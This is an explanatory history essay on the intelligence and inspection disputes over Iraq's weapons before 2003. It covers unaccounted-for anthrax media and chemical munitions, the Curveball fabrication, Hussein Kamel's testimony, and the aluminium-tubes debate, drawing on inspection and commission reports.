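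1. *The medium was really missing.* Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes, so the gap was about 5 per cent of the total. UNMOVIC found that the overall account balanced to within a few per cent. It also noted that UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of about 1,400 kilograms of "unknown" medium, and that nobody was sure how much Iraq had bought locally.
2. *Iraq used it.* The medium might have been lost, stolen or thrown away. Iraq said that it had lost some, including 167 kilograms of yeast extract.
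3. *It was the right kind.* By UNMOVIC's figures, 7,000 litres of anthrax require 140 kilograms of yeast extract. At that rate 26,000 litres require 520 kilograms, so the estimate depends on one ingredient that made up only part of Iraq's medium.
4. *Iraq had the fermenters and the time.* UNSCOM estimated that Iraq's equipment could have made 22,000 to 39,000 litres in total. Iraq said that the fermenters had often stood idle. Annual reports supported this for 1988 and 1990, but there were none for 1989 and 1991.
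5. *Iraq kept the anthrax.* It must not have destroyed it in 1991 along with the rest.
6. *The anthrax was still usable.* It had to survive more than eleven years of storage.

Any anthrax left unaccounted for could still have been alive, depending on storage conditions that nobody knew. UNMOVIC thought that spores in liquid could survive for 15 years "if properly stored", and that dried spores would keep indefinitely. Iraq had tried to buy a special dryer in 1989, but the foreign company could not get an export licence. UNMOVIC had no evidence that Iraq had dried anthrax in bulk, though by 1993 Iraq was drying large quantities of a related bacterium, supposedly as an insecticide.

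Estimates of the extra anthrax varied widely. According to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM had put it at 6,000 to 16,000 litres. The US Congressional Research Service's *Iraqi Chemical & Biological Weapons (CBW) Capabilities* gave a figure of over 16,000 litres. The State Department estimated 26,000 litres, and UNMOVIC itself estimated 7,000.

Besides the growth medium, UNMOVIC had "credible information", from a source it did not name, that at the time of the Gulf War Iraq held 7,000 litres more biological agent than it had declared. UNMOVIC thought this was most likely all anthrax. Fermenters at Al Hakam and at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant could have made about that much in the first two weeks of January 1991. Iraq denied ever making anthrax at the vaccine plant, but UNSCOM had found traces of it there in two fermenters and a mobile tank, and a senior scientist said the fermenters had been running that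 month. Iraq also had a reason to make more. It planned to turn 12 aircraft fuel tanks into sprayers that would have needed over 24,000 litres, but by its own account it had only about 3,400 litres left after filling its bombs and warheads.

UNMOVIC then argued that Iraq had moved its bulk agent away from Al Hakam before the war, including about 10,000 litres of anthrax. Iraq said it had destroyed all the agent at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC thought it unlikely that Iraq would have brought anthrax back to a site where it expected inspectors any day. It concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that the 10,000 litres had not been destroyed and might still exist.

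This is a good argument that Iraq's account of 1991 was false, but Iraq could still have destroyed the anthrax somewhere else or at another time. UNMOVIC allowed for this when it asked for proof in case Iraq had destroyed it later than declared. UNSCOM had found live anthrax at the declared disposal site, so Iraq had probably dumped at least some there.

In December 2002 Blix asked why Iraq had left a table of imported growth media out of the declaration. In February 2003 Iraq acknowledged that it had omitted about 650 kilograms imported in 1988 and said it had counted them in "the lost quantity". The correction made the declared imports more accurate but did not show where the medium had gone.

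### Shells, bombs and bulk agent

Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells of mustard gas shortly after the Gulf War, and that the gas would have decayed anyway. UNSCOM disproved the claim about decay when it recovered a dozen similar shells and found the mustard still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years. The missing shells would therefore have been usable if they existed, though according to UNMOVIC they held only "a couple of tonnes" of mustard. In March 2003 an Iraqi commission suggested that there might never have been 550 missing shells, because Iraq had based its count on approximations.

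The 400 aerial bombs on the State Department's list were probably R-400s, which could carry chemical or biological agents. Iraq made 1,550 R-400s and said it had secretly destroyed more than 1,000, including 157 containing biological agents. In the report that Türk and van Walsum forwarded, UNSCOM wrote that it could not account for about 500 because of "the state and extent of their destruction", which means that Iraq had destroyed some of them too thoroughly for inspectors to count.

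The JIC wrote that inspectors could not account for up to 360 tonnes of bulk chemical agent. That is about 9 per cent of the roughly 3,860 tonnes Iraq had declared making. The 360 tonnes included 1.5 tonnes of VX, the amount Iraq said it had made in 1990 and dumped in 1991. UNSCOM had taken samples at the site but could not work out how much VX Iraq had dumped there.

The figure of about 30,000 munitions meant different things in different papers. The U.S. State Department called them empty munitions that Iraq could fill with chemical agents. In its assessment, the JIC called them "special munitions for delivery of chemical and biological agents", without the word "empty".

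### The VX on the warheads

In two disputes in 1998, inspectors had evidence that contradicted Iraq, not just a gap in its accounting. One was about VX. By then Iraq admitted making 3.9 tonnes of it, but said that the VX had spoiled quickly and that it had never put any into weapons, apart from three bombs and a rocket for storage tests.

UNSCOM dug up pieces of missile warheads that Iraq had secretly destroyed, and an American military laboratory in Aberdeen, Maryland, tested them in April and May 1998. The laboratory found breakdown products of VX on 11 fragments, according to IPS. UNMOVIC reported that the tests also detected a chemical used to stabilize VX. Iraq called the findings false and accused Washington of inventing them. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, agreed to have American, French and Swiss experts test other pieces of the same warheads.

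One of the three laboratories found a breakdown product of nerve agents in a single sample, but it could also have come from nerve agent ingredients or, some experts thought, from a detergent. The other two found no trace of nerve agent. Tariq Aziz said that the new tests proved Iraq right. But all three laboratories also found breakdown products of compounds used for decontamination. Iraq had said that these warheads had only ever held alcohols, and it is hard to see why anyone would have decontaminated them if that were true.

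International experts convened by UNSCOM in October 1998 concluded that both findings conflicted with Iraq's account. Their conclusion was reasonable, because the laboratories had tested different pieces of metal and a clean piece in July did not disprove the contamination found on another in May. The Congressional Research Service overstated the chemical evidence when it wrote that the fragments had been found "to contain VX".

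If the Aberdeen result was right, Iraq had lied about putting VX into warheads before 1991. This would not mean that Iraq still had VX, because the fragments came from warheads it had destroyed. UNSCOM had recovered or otherwise accepted the remains of at least 43 of the 45 chemical and biological warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret.

How long VX lasted also depended on how it was made. UNMOVIC estimated that VX made by the method Iraq had used in its plants lasted one to eight weeks. A longer and more difficult method could have produced VX that was still usable in 2003, but UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq had made significant quantities that way before the Gulf War. But UNMOVIC had other reasons for suspicion. Inspectors had found the stabilizer spread over a large area of ground, in amounts far above the few grams that Iraq had declared, and Iraq's accounts for all the key ingredients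 contained discrepancies.

### The Air Force document

The other dispute was about the Air Force document, which Iraqi officials had taken from an inspector in July 1998 and kept for more than four years, although the Security Council demanded it back. According to Türk and van Walsum's enclosure, if the document was right, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. UNSCOM wrote that this "invalidates the starting point" of its accounts. UNSCOM's estimate of the chemical weapons left in 1991 depended on how many Iraq had used against Iran, so if Iraq had used fewer bombs, more were unaccounted for.

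UNMOVIC later put the difference at 6,526 bombs, or about 1,000 tonnes of agent, mostly mustard gas. The gap, which came from a single document, was nearly three times the JIC's 360 tonnes.

Iraq replied that an officer had compiled the figures in 1995 and that they were incomplete because they left out three airbases that had been occupied in 1991 and whose records had been destroyed. This could have been true, since an incomplete count would give a lower number, just as lower use would. Checking it required separate records from the bases or the officer himself. UNMOVIC asked for the officer's name and whereabouts, and was still reviewing the explanation in March 2003.

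The age of the weapons helped Iraq's case less for mustard than for nerve agent, because mustard in artillery shells had kept well for over twelve years. Iraqi documents described many leaks from mustard bombs, caused by pressure from the decaying agent, but UNMOVIC thought some usable bombs might remain.

### From "unable to account for" to "has"

In its assessment of 18 December 2002, the JIC wrote that the inspectors had been "unable to account for" the agents, growth media and munitions. In the next paragraph it summarized the September dossier with the statement that "Iraq has a useable chemical and biological weapons capability". The dossier rested on intelligence reports, so the JIC did not infer this capability from the unaccounted-for material. But a minister who read the two paragraphs together could easily mistake the missing tonnes for the size of the arsenal.

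The U.S. State Department went from unaccounted-for growth medium to undeclared anthrax within three lines. It first said that Iraq "did not verifiably account for" the medium, then that the medium was enough to produce 26,000 litres of anthrax, and finally asked why Iraq had left "these dangerous agents" out of its declaration. It stated none of the six assumptions behind this change.

British defence analysts did something similar with missiles, though more cautiously. They complained that Iraq had not dealt with "the possible existence of a residual operational missile force", and their first piece of evidence was the two missiles that UNSCOM could not trace.

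### Who had to prove it

UNSCOM refused in 1998 to take over the burden of proof from Iraq. It held that supporting the figures on both sides of the balance was "Iraq's responsibility alone", and it blamed the need for so much detective work almost entirely on Iraq's poor disclosures, secret destruction and concealment. Blix agreed that the open questions were serious. The Iraq Inquiry quotes him as saying that the two 1999 reports pointed to "lack of evidence and inconsistencies" that Iraq had to resolve.

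This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the inspectors were unreasonable, and it justified keeping the sanctions and inspections in place. But a rule about who must prove something only settles who loses when the proof is missing. A shopkeeper who has thrown away his receipts may have to pay tax on money he really spent, and the tax office can insist on this without believing he still has the money.

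In June 1998 UNSCOM drew up a list of priority issues and wrote that if Iraq could not settle them, this would "point to more ominous explanations" for the other gaps. That inference holds only if a disarmed Iraq could have settled the issues, as UNSCOM believed it could.

By 2003 the inspectors were less sure that every question had an answer. The resolution that created UNMOVIC said that Iraq's tasks must be "clearly defined and precise". UNMOVIC understood this as protecting Iraq from new demands once Iraq had met the old ones. UNMOVIC found it easy to describe each problem but often hard to list everything that might solve it. It usually asked Iraq to present the missing items or provide credible evidence that they had been destroyed.

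In February 2003 Iraq offered to measure how much VX it had poured into the ground, and proposed using advanced technology to examine the site where it said it had destroyed the anthrax. UNMOVIC doubted that this would be enough. Even an exact figure for the dumped VX would not show whether Iraq had been able to make VX that stayed stable in storage. UNMOVIC decided that more questions about yeast extract, the ingredient on which the anthrax estimates depended, were "unwarranted", because the answers were unlikely to make the material balance more precise.

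UNMOVIC thought that if a question could not be settled, stronger monitoring might "provide compensation and confidence". Inspectors could check whether Iraq was making new weapons, even if they never learned exactly what had happened to the old ones in 1991.

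## Curveball and the informants who said otherwise

Nearly all the evidence that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany whom American officials code-named Curveball. UNSCOM's inspectors had looked for such vehicles for years and found none. Largely on Curveball's word, the US intelligence agencies went from judging that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging that it had them, and the State Department then faulted Iraq's declaration for omitting the factories. Yet in 1995 a far better-placed Iraqi had told the inspectors that the weapons were gone.

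### The engineer in Munich

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and asked for asylum, according to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007). He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had worked on a secret project to make biological agents on vehicles, which would be hard for inspectors to find. He claimed that Iraq had built seven mobile units and that three had begun production, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *ISG Investigation of Iraq's Reported Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Capability*. He named six sites and said that a real programme of seed purification plants served as cover.

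The BND would not let Americans question Curveball, saying he would refuse to speak to them. He talked in English and Arabic, the Germans wrote up the interviews in German, and the Americans translated the result into English. The material went to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that handles human sources. The DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

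Nobody on the American side established whether Curveball was telling the truth about himself. According to the *Case Study* by the Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush appointed to examine the intelligence failure, defence officials later said that they had been only a "conduit" and that a source was valid if analysts believed him. But analysts could only check whether the reports were consistent and technically plausible. The CIA's weapons analysts found nothing "obviously wrong" with them. The detail impressed them, and they thought it made sense that Iraq would have moved to mobile plants in 1995 to escape the inspectors.

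Curveball's story could pass those tests because he had inside knowledge. The Iraq Survey Group later established that he had had access to both the seed project and the old biological weapons programme, so he could describe real people and buildings. Analysts in Washington could confirm those parts of his account.

The agencies' wording became more certain over two years. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts had dropped both caveats and judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. The Silberman-Robb Commission dates only one new report on mobile plants to those ten months, apart from Curveball's own further reports, and it came from another asylum seeker. In late September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA director, told senators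 "we know" that Iraq could make agents in mobile units.

That October the agencies issued their National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment for policymakers. They wrote with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. Their judgment had changed mainly because of the reports of mobile plants, and partly because of Iraq's unaccounted-for stocks and civilian laboratories.

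### Four sources

The estimate attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four.

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA and the DIA withdrew them all in 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1, in June 2001 | He took it back in October 2003, but the DIA never withdrew it |
| A man introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam | 1, in early 2002 | The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but left the report in circulation |
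| A fourth informant | 1, about trucks and railway cars | The Iraq Survey Group could not corroborate it |

Curveball supplied about 100 of the 103 reports. One of the other three came from the exile group's source, whom the DIA had marked as a liar in a May 2002 notice. Nobody had attached the notice to his original report, so analysts began using his information again in July 2002, and Powell used it in his speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended both meetings at which Powell's team checked the speech, on 2 and 3 February 2003, but did not realise that the information under discussion came from this source.

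There is no evidence that the four men discussed their accounts with each other, and CIA investigators later found no link between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress. But people who have never met can repeat the same rumour. UNSCOM had found Iraqi military documents that mentioned "mobile fermentation" and had been searching for the vehicles, so an exile hoping to interest Western officials might have heard of the idea, though nobody has shown that any of these four did.

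The analysts also cited the second asylum seeker as a reason to believe Curveball. The second man had described a transportable plant near Baghdad where Iraq was filling warheads. When satellite pictures did not show it, the analysts kept his report and assumed that Iraq was hiding the plant. A CIA memorandum to a senior policymaker applied the same reasoning to the inspectors: "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden." Under this reasoning, no failed search could count as evidence that the vehicles did not exist.

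### Early warnings

Only one American, a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA, met Curveball before the war. The official went in May 2000 to see whether Curveball had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, because he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed several of his co-workers. The results were inconclusive. The official noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the BND was calling him "out of control" and could not find him.

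Curveball's drinking and disappearances did not prove that he was lying, and the analysts were entitled to give them limited weight. They had less excuse for dismissing evidence against the story itself. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services noticed that satellite pictures of a site he had described showed a wall across the path he said the vehicles used. The analysts set this aside because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his account, and suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

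In April 2002 another foreign service that received Curveball's reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said. But it had doubts about his reliability, and found some of his behaviour "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators".

The most direct warning came around the time the agencies finished the October estimate. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, had lunch with the BND's representative in Washington and asked for access to Curveball. According to Drumheller, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and added that the BND would deny all this in public. Prados relates that Tenet gave a different version in his memoir. In that version the German, when asked years later, denied calling Curveball a fabricator and said he had warned only that Curveball was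 a single source whom nobody could verify. Even that milder warning would have contradicted what policymakers had just read in the estimate.

Drumheller told the Silberman-Robb Commission that he passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the analysts had other evidence and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". The DIA had left the checking to the analysts, who took comfort from the BND's official support. The CIA's head of operations, James Pavitt, did not recall knowing how much depended on Curveball.

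### "It works"

The argument over Curveball peaked in the week when Washington judged Iraq's declaration. On 18 December 2002 the CIA again asked the BND for access to him. On 19 December the executive assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, held a meeting to "resolve precisely how we judge Curveball's reporting on mobile BW [biological warfare] labs".

Margaret Henoch, one of Drumheller's group chiefs, argued that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. She said that nobody had vetted him, that his stories had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. In her view, the confirmed details showed only that he had been to the places he described, and he could have taken some of the rest from published material. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another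 source, and questioned whether Henoch knew the reports well enough to judge. The analyst prevailed, and the assistant later said that she was the person he looked to for answers on the case.

On the same day, the State Department published its list of omissions, which faulted Iraq for mentioning only refrigeration vehicles and food-testing laboratories. So the United States publicly criticized Iraq for leaving out the alleged factories while CIA officers were still arguing over whether their main witness was reliable.

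This made the reasoning circular. Curveball's story implied that the declaration was false, and a false declaration implied that Iraq was still hiding weapons, which made his story more believable. Iraq could not break the circle by denying that it had the vehicles, so someone would have had to check Curveball's claims.

On 20 December McLaughlin's assistant wrote a note summarising the case for believing Curveball. It mentioned that the BND might be lowering its opinion of him, but gave five reasons for confidence: the technical detail, intelligence confirming that some of the buildings existed, the documents about mobile fermentation, the second asylum seeker's report, and "Confirmation/replication of the described design by U.S. contractors (it works)."

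Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, concluded in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* (2006) that graphic artists at Battelle, a research contractor, had drawn some pictures for the CIA. Nobody appears to have built a mock-up or produced any agent, or even a harmless substitute, although the account above reads as though somebody had. He also found that the artists apparently drew the equipment that CIA staff and the contractor thought a mobile production vehicle would need, rather than working from a detailed description by Curveball.

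Leitenberg acknowledged that later information might prove him wrong, and McLaughlin had described the work differently in 2005, saying that an independent laboratory had assessed Curveball's processes as "workable engineering designs". Either way, the note overstated the evidence. A workable design shows only that Iraq could have built such a plant, which nobody disputed. If Leitenberg is right, the drawings were the CIA's own idea of a mobile laboratory and so could not confirm anything Curveball had said. The pictures still went into one of the President's daily briefings and then into Powell's presentation to the Security Council.

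### Who was told before the speech

On 20 December the BND again refused access to Curveball but agreed that the Americans could use his information in public if they protected him as a source. A letter from the head of the BND to Tenet arrived by cable that day, but Tenet later wrote that he never saw it. Accounts of the next six weeks conflict.

Henoch said that she and Drumheller took their concerns to Pavitt within a day or so of the meeting, and that he told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball. Pavitt did not recall the conversation, though he agreed that the decision belonged to the analysts.

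In late January 2003 Drumheller saw a draft of Powell's speech and, by his account, crossed out the Curveball material. He said he then warned McLaughlin in person that the source might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin remembered no such meeting, found none in his official calendar, and called it inconceivable that he would have let the material through after a warning. Henoch and Pavitt remembered Drumheller telling them about the exchange around that time. McLaughlin did remember asking the weapons analyst about Curveball in January or February and receiving strong assurances, which suggests some doubt had reached him.

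On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany reported that the BND had been unable to verify Curveball's information and that he was "problematical". It urged "the most serious consideration" before anyone used him on such an important subject. On 3 February McLaughlin's assistant asked for a fresh check on Curveball's whereabouts, partly because the CIA wanted no "unwelcome surprises" if he spoke to the press. Another CIA official wrote in an e-mail, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2004), that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning, if you honestly have reservations". The newspaper found no evidence that anyone gave such a warning.

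Tenet called Drumheller from New York on the night before the speech. Both men agreed that Tenet wanted a phone number. Drumheller said he also warned Tenet that the German reporting had problems, and that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. According to Tenet, Curveball never came up.

The surviving documents do not fully support either side. They show that people close to McLaughlin had the doubts in writing, but the doubts were milder in these documents than people later remembered. In her e-mail before the December meeting, Henoch judged that Curveball had some access to some of the information and was "embellishing, a bit". The Silberman-Robb Commission was confident that doubts reached McLaughlin in some form, but found no evidence that CIA leaders passed them to Powell.

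Powell told the Security Council on 5 February that other sources had corroborated an eyewitness account of the mobile plants. *Contested Case* (2003), a critique published the next day, found that the mobile plants were his only specific evidence of new weapons systems.

### The wall

In April and May 2003 American-led forces in Iraq captured two trailers carrying tanks and pipes. The CIA showed photographs to Curveball, who recognised components like those he had described, and on 28 May the CIA and the DIA announced that they had probably found the mobile plants. The trailers seemed to corroborate Curveball's account, but he had helped to identify them. According to Leitenberg, the DIA had received a draft report from its own experts on 27 May, concluding that the trailers made hydrogen. The Iraq Survey Group came to the same conclusion.

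Its investigators also identified nearly ninety people who might have known about the plants in Curveball's story and interviewed more than sixty of them. None confirmed the story, and the men he had named as the plants' designers had never heard of him. The investigators made six visits to the seed plant at Djerf al-Nadaf, one of his six sites. He had described vehicles driving in through the ends of a building, but the end walls were continuous sheet metal with no sign that there had ever been doors. Block walls two metres high obstructed the approach on three sides, and they had stood there since 1997 at the latest, when a unit was supposedly on the site. At another site the doorways were too low for trailers of the size he had described.

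The Iraq Survey Group wrote only that it was "unable to confirm" the existence of mobile plants. Some of those interviewed were evasive, looters had destroyed one site, and someone had altered the main warehouse at Djerf al-Nadaf in 1999.

The checks on Curveball himself were more conclusive. His office in Baghdad had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said it had started the secret project. He claimed to have witnessed an accident in 1998 that killed twelve workers, but his family said he was abroad at the time, and travel records confirmed it. By the end of October 2003 the analysts in Iraq had concluded that his reports were "all false". CIA managers resisted this conclusion for months. Some of their own analysts still defended him, and the managers feared disowning him and then learning that his story was true.

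The BND finally let the CIA question Curveball in March 2004. The interviewers showed him satellite pictures of Djerf al-Nadaf, and he could not or would not explain how trailers had got past the wall, which foreign services had pointed out in 2001. The CIA formally withdrew his reports in May, more than a year after the invasion.

In February 2011 Curveball admitted to the Guardian that he had invented the story, according to a reprint of the interview in Common Dreams (2011). "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime," he said, according to the Deccan Herald. The CIA had suspected that he wanted permanent asylum. If he lied to stay in Germany, he might well have preferred, eleven years later, to say he had done it for his country, though he may have had both motives. He also said that he had withdrawn the story once, when the BND confronted him with a denial from his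 former boss, but that the BND continued to take him seriously, according to DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel*.

### What Hussein Kamel said

On the evening of 22 August 1995, two weeks after he fled to Jordan, Hussein Kamel talked to UN inspectors in Amman for about three hours. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, came with the missile inspector Nikita Smidovich and Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), which Smidovich wrote from an interpreter's translation, Kamel said that "nothing remained" of the biological weapons and that there was "not a single missile left". He also said, "I ordered destruction of all chemical weapons."

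His account differed in places from the government's. He said that Iraq had put VX into bombs at the end of the war with Iran, which Iraq still denied three years later. He also said that it had kept missile blueprints and moulds, and that the Special Guards were hiding two missile launchers and computer disks on the nuclear programme. When Smidovich asked why Iraq had kept launchers without missiles, he answered that it was "the first step to return to production". He said that scientists had taken documents home, and he predicted "a new war of searches".

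The interview contained evidence that Iraq had destroyed the weapons, but also that it had kept the means and perhaps the intention to make more. American officials cited Kamel in public as evidence of Iraq's lies. Bush referred to him in his televised speech of 7 October 2002, days before Congress voted on the war, and Powell did so on 5 February 2003, according to Democracy Now!. Newsweek disclosed Kamel's statement that the weapons had been destroyed in its issue of 3 March 2003, less than a month before the invasion. FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* pointed out that Kamel had until then been best known for exposing Iraq's biological deceptions.

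There were reasons to be cautious about Kamel's account. He told the inspectors that he had not been involved in any of the regime's wrongdoing, although he had organised much of the hiding. He was vague about dates, saying first that Iraq had destroyed the weapons after inspection teams arrived and then that it had destroyed them before. When Smidovich objected that inspectors had found no traces of the destruction, Kamel could offer only a burial place that he said they had already found. He went back to Iraq in 1996 and was killed shortly afterwards, so nobody could question him again.

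### The foreign minister

The CIA may have had another informant in 2002. In March 2006 NBC News named Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, as a secret source for the agency. The next month Drumheller said on CBS that the source had told the CIA that Iraq "had no active weapons of mass destruction program", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Spook Spin*. Drumheller also said that the White House lost interest in the source because "the policy was set", according to Dawn's *CIA warned Bush of no weapons in Iraq*. DefenceTalk's *Bush knew Saddam had no weapons of mass destruction* calls the information accurate in every detail and objects that the agencies left it out of the October estimate.

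Three Republican senators disputed this in an addition to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). According to the passage copied on Wikipedia's *Talk:Naji Sabri*, they wrote that "not a single document" in the case showed the source denying that Iraq had weapons programmes, and that all the information so far showed him saying that it did. Drumheller replied that they interpreted the material differently and that he thought he was right.

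The senators cited documents, while Drumheller relied on his knowledge of the case, and an outsider can't settle the dispute without the CIA's original reports. The senators' claim deserves somewhat more weight because it is more specific and easier to disprove. The two sides may also have been talking about different things, since a source could say that Iraq had no nuclear bomb and no active production but had kept some chemical weapons or hoped to make more.

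### By what standard

Drumheller conceded that Sabri was only one source, but complained that the administration had accepted other single sources without corroboration, such as the one on uranium from Niger. The same complaint applies to Curveball, regardless of what Sabri said. The analysts said they believed Curveball because he gave technical detail, other evidence supported parts of his story, and the story made sense. Kamel met the first two criteria at least as well. Inspectors who knew the files had questioned him face to face, he had run the weapons programmes, and he had admitted things that Iraq was still concealing.

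Their motives were also a reason to believe Kamel over Curveball. Curveball's story helped him stay in Germany and, he later said, helped bring down Saddam. Kamel told the inspectors that he would work against the regime, and saying that it still had chemical weapons would have served that purpose better than saying that he had destroyed them.

The best argument for discounting him is that he left in 1995 and could not know what Iraq did afterward, especially once the inspectors left in 1998. His word was therefore not proof that Iraq was disarmed in 2002. But the shells, bombs and anthrax that governments were calling unaccounted for dated from 1991 or earlier, and he was about the best possible witness to what had happened to them. Policymakers did not have to believe him outright, but they needed to hear both halves of his testimony, with the same warnings attached to each.

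The Silberman-Robb Commission noted that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy the stocks, so even a minister outside that circle might sincerely have told the CIA that Iraq still had them. Kamel, by contrast, had given the order to destroy them.

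## Aluminium tubes, uranium papers and the inspections of 2002 and 2003

The claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme was based mainly on its attempt to buy aluminium tubes, not on an informant like Curveball. Some officials also relied on papers about a uranium deal with Niger. Inspectors could check both pieces of evidence directly, by measuring the tubes and comparing signatures on the papers, and had done so by 7 March 2003. In the same months they searched hundreds of sites for chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

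### Why a centrifuge needs strong tubes

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that a bomb needs in concentrated form. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. One way to separate them is to turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in a cylinder called a rotor. The heavier gas moves towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle becomes very slightly richer in uranium-235. An enrichment plant therefore passes the gas through thousands of spinning rotors.

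A centrifuge rotor separates better the faster it spins, but its wall must be strong enough to hold together. At 90,000 revolutions a minute, the surface of an 81-millimetre-wide tube like those Iraq wanted moves at about 380 metres a second. Each gram of metal then pulls outwards as hard as a weight of more than 360 kilograms, which would burst soft aluminium. But a rocket casing also has to be light and strong, because the burning fuel presses on it from inside, so the strength of the tubes did not show what Iraq wanted them for.

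### The CIA against the Energy Department

In March 2001 intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was looking for tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. American agencies got samples from a shipment that never reached Iraq. According to the Silberman-Robb Commission, the CIA judged that the tubes were for centrifuges and called them "compelling evidence" of a renewed enrichment programme. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, judged that the tubes would make poor rockets, which strengthened the CIA's confidence.

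The Energy Department, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were more likely meant for the Nasser 81, an Iraqi artillery rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. Both sides of the dispute based their conclusions on the same features of the tubes.

| Feature | The case for centrifuges | The case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Its strength suggested a nuclear use | Fourteen countries had used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared using it in the Nasser 81 in 1996 |
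| Wall thickness | Close to two old centrifuge designs, and too thick for a rocket | Identical to the Nasser 81, and too thick for a good centrifuge |
| Precision | Tighter than a rocket needs | Looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy a design |
| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube, which showed high priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

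The CIA also had the tubes tested by the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which found that they could enrich uranium, but badly. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 separated four to five times as much. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with the new tubes to make one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines. The Energy Department pointed out that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run so many. The quantity is much easier to explain if the tubes were for rockets that an army would fire in salvos.

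The CIA's best reply was that Iraq would build the centrifuge it could rather than the ideal one, and that without extensive foreign help it had only ever managed older aluminium designs. This was reasonable, but the Energy Department answered that the inventor of one of those designs had never got it beyond a pilot plant.

Further tests did not settle the dispute, and a former senior official compared them to "throwing a lighted match into gasoline". In an early trial a contractor spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute, but the agencies treated the result as only a rough indication. In January 2003 the contractors' first results suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the test equipment might have failed instead of the tubes, and the contractors sent a correction. The CIA took this as proof that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions a minute, but the Energy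 Department was not persuaded.

The tubes fitted the Nasser 81 rocket exactly. Every agency agreed that they could also be used in a centrifuge, yet most of the argument was about that instead of the more useful question of which purpose they fitted better. The Energy Department had published the rocket's measurements in August 2001, but the Army's two main rocket analysts said they had not known them when they judged in September 2002 that use in a rocket was "highly unlikely". That month a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

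Analysts at the CIA and the Army centre explained away the match by calling the rocket a "cover story". A state hiding its real purpose might order tubes that matched a rocket it had already declared, but those tubes would suit that purpose poorly and need extensive reworking, which would undo the precision it had paid for.

In the October 2002 estimate, most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion, citing Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear staff together, and the reports about African uranium. A department analyst later told the Silberman-Robb Commission that there had been no political pressure, but that the department had not wanted to say before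 the war that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was more cautious about the tubes, noting that no definitive intelligence tied them to a nuclear programme.

### How the IAEA tested the rocket explanation

Iraq told the IAEA in November 2002 that it had tried several times to import the tubes, and that they were for 81-millimetre rockets. The missile part of the declaration described such a rocket, made from aluminium tubes, and Blix told the Security Council on 19 December that Iraq had disclosed the rocket before.

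If the tubes were for rockets, as Iraq said, it should have had a working rocket programme, with records that went back years and explained why it demanded such precision. IAEA inspectors visited the production and storage sites, took samples of the tubes, interviewed staff and read the contracts. ElBaradei reported the first results on 27 January 2003 in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. He said the tubes appeared to be consistent with rockets and unsuitable for centrifuges unless modified, though trying to buy them was prohibited whatever they were for. On 14 February he confirmed that Iraq had been making such rockets, but said the agency was still investigating whether the tubes were meant for centrifuges, according to extracts in the Los Angeles Times (2003).

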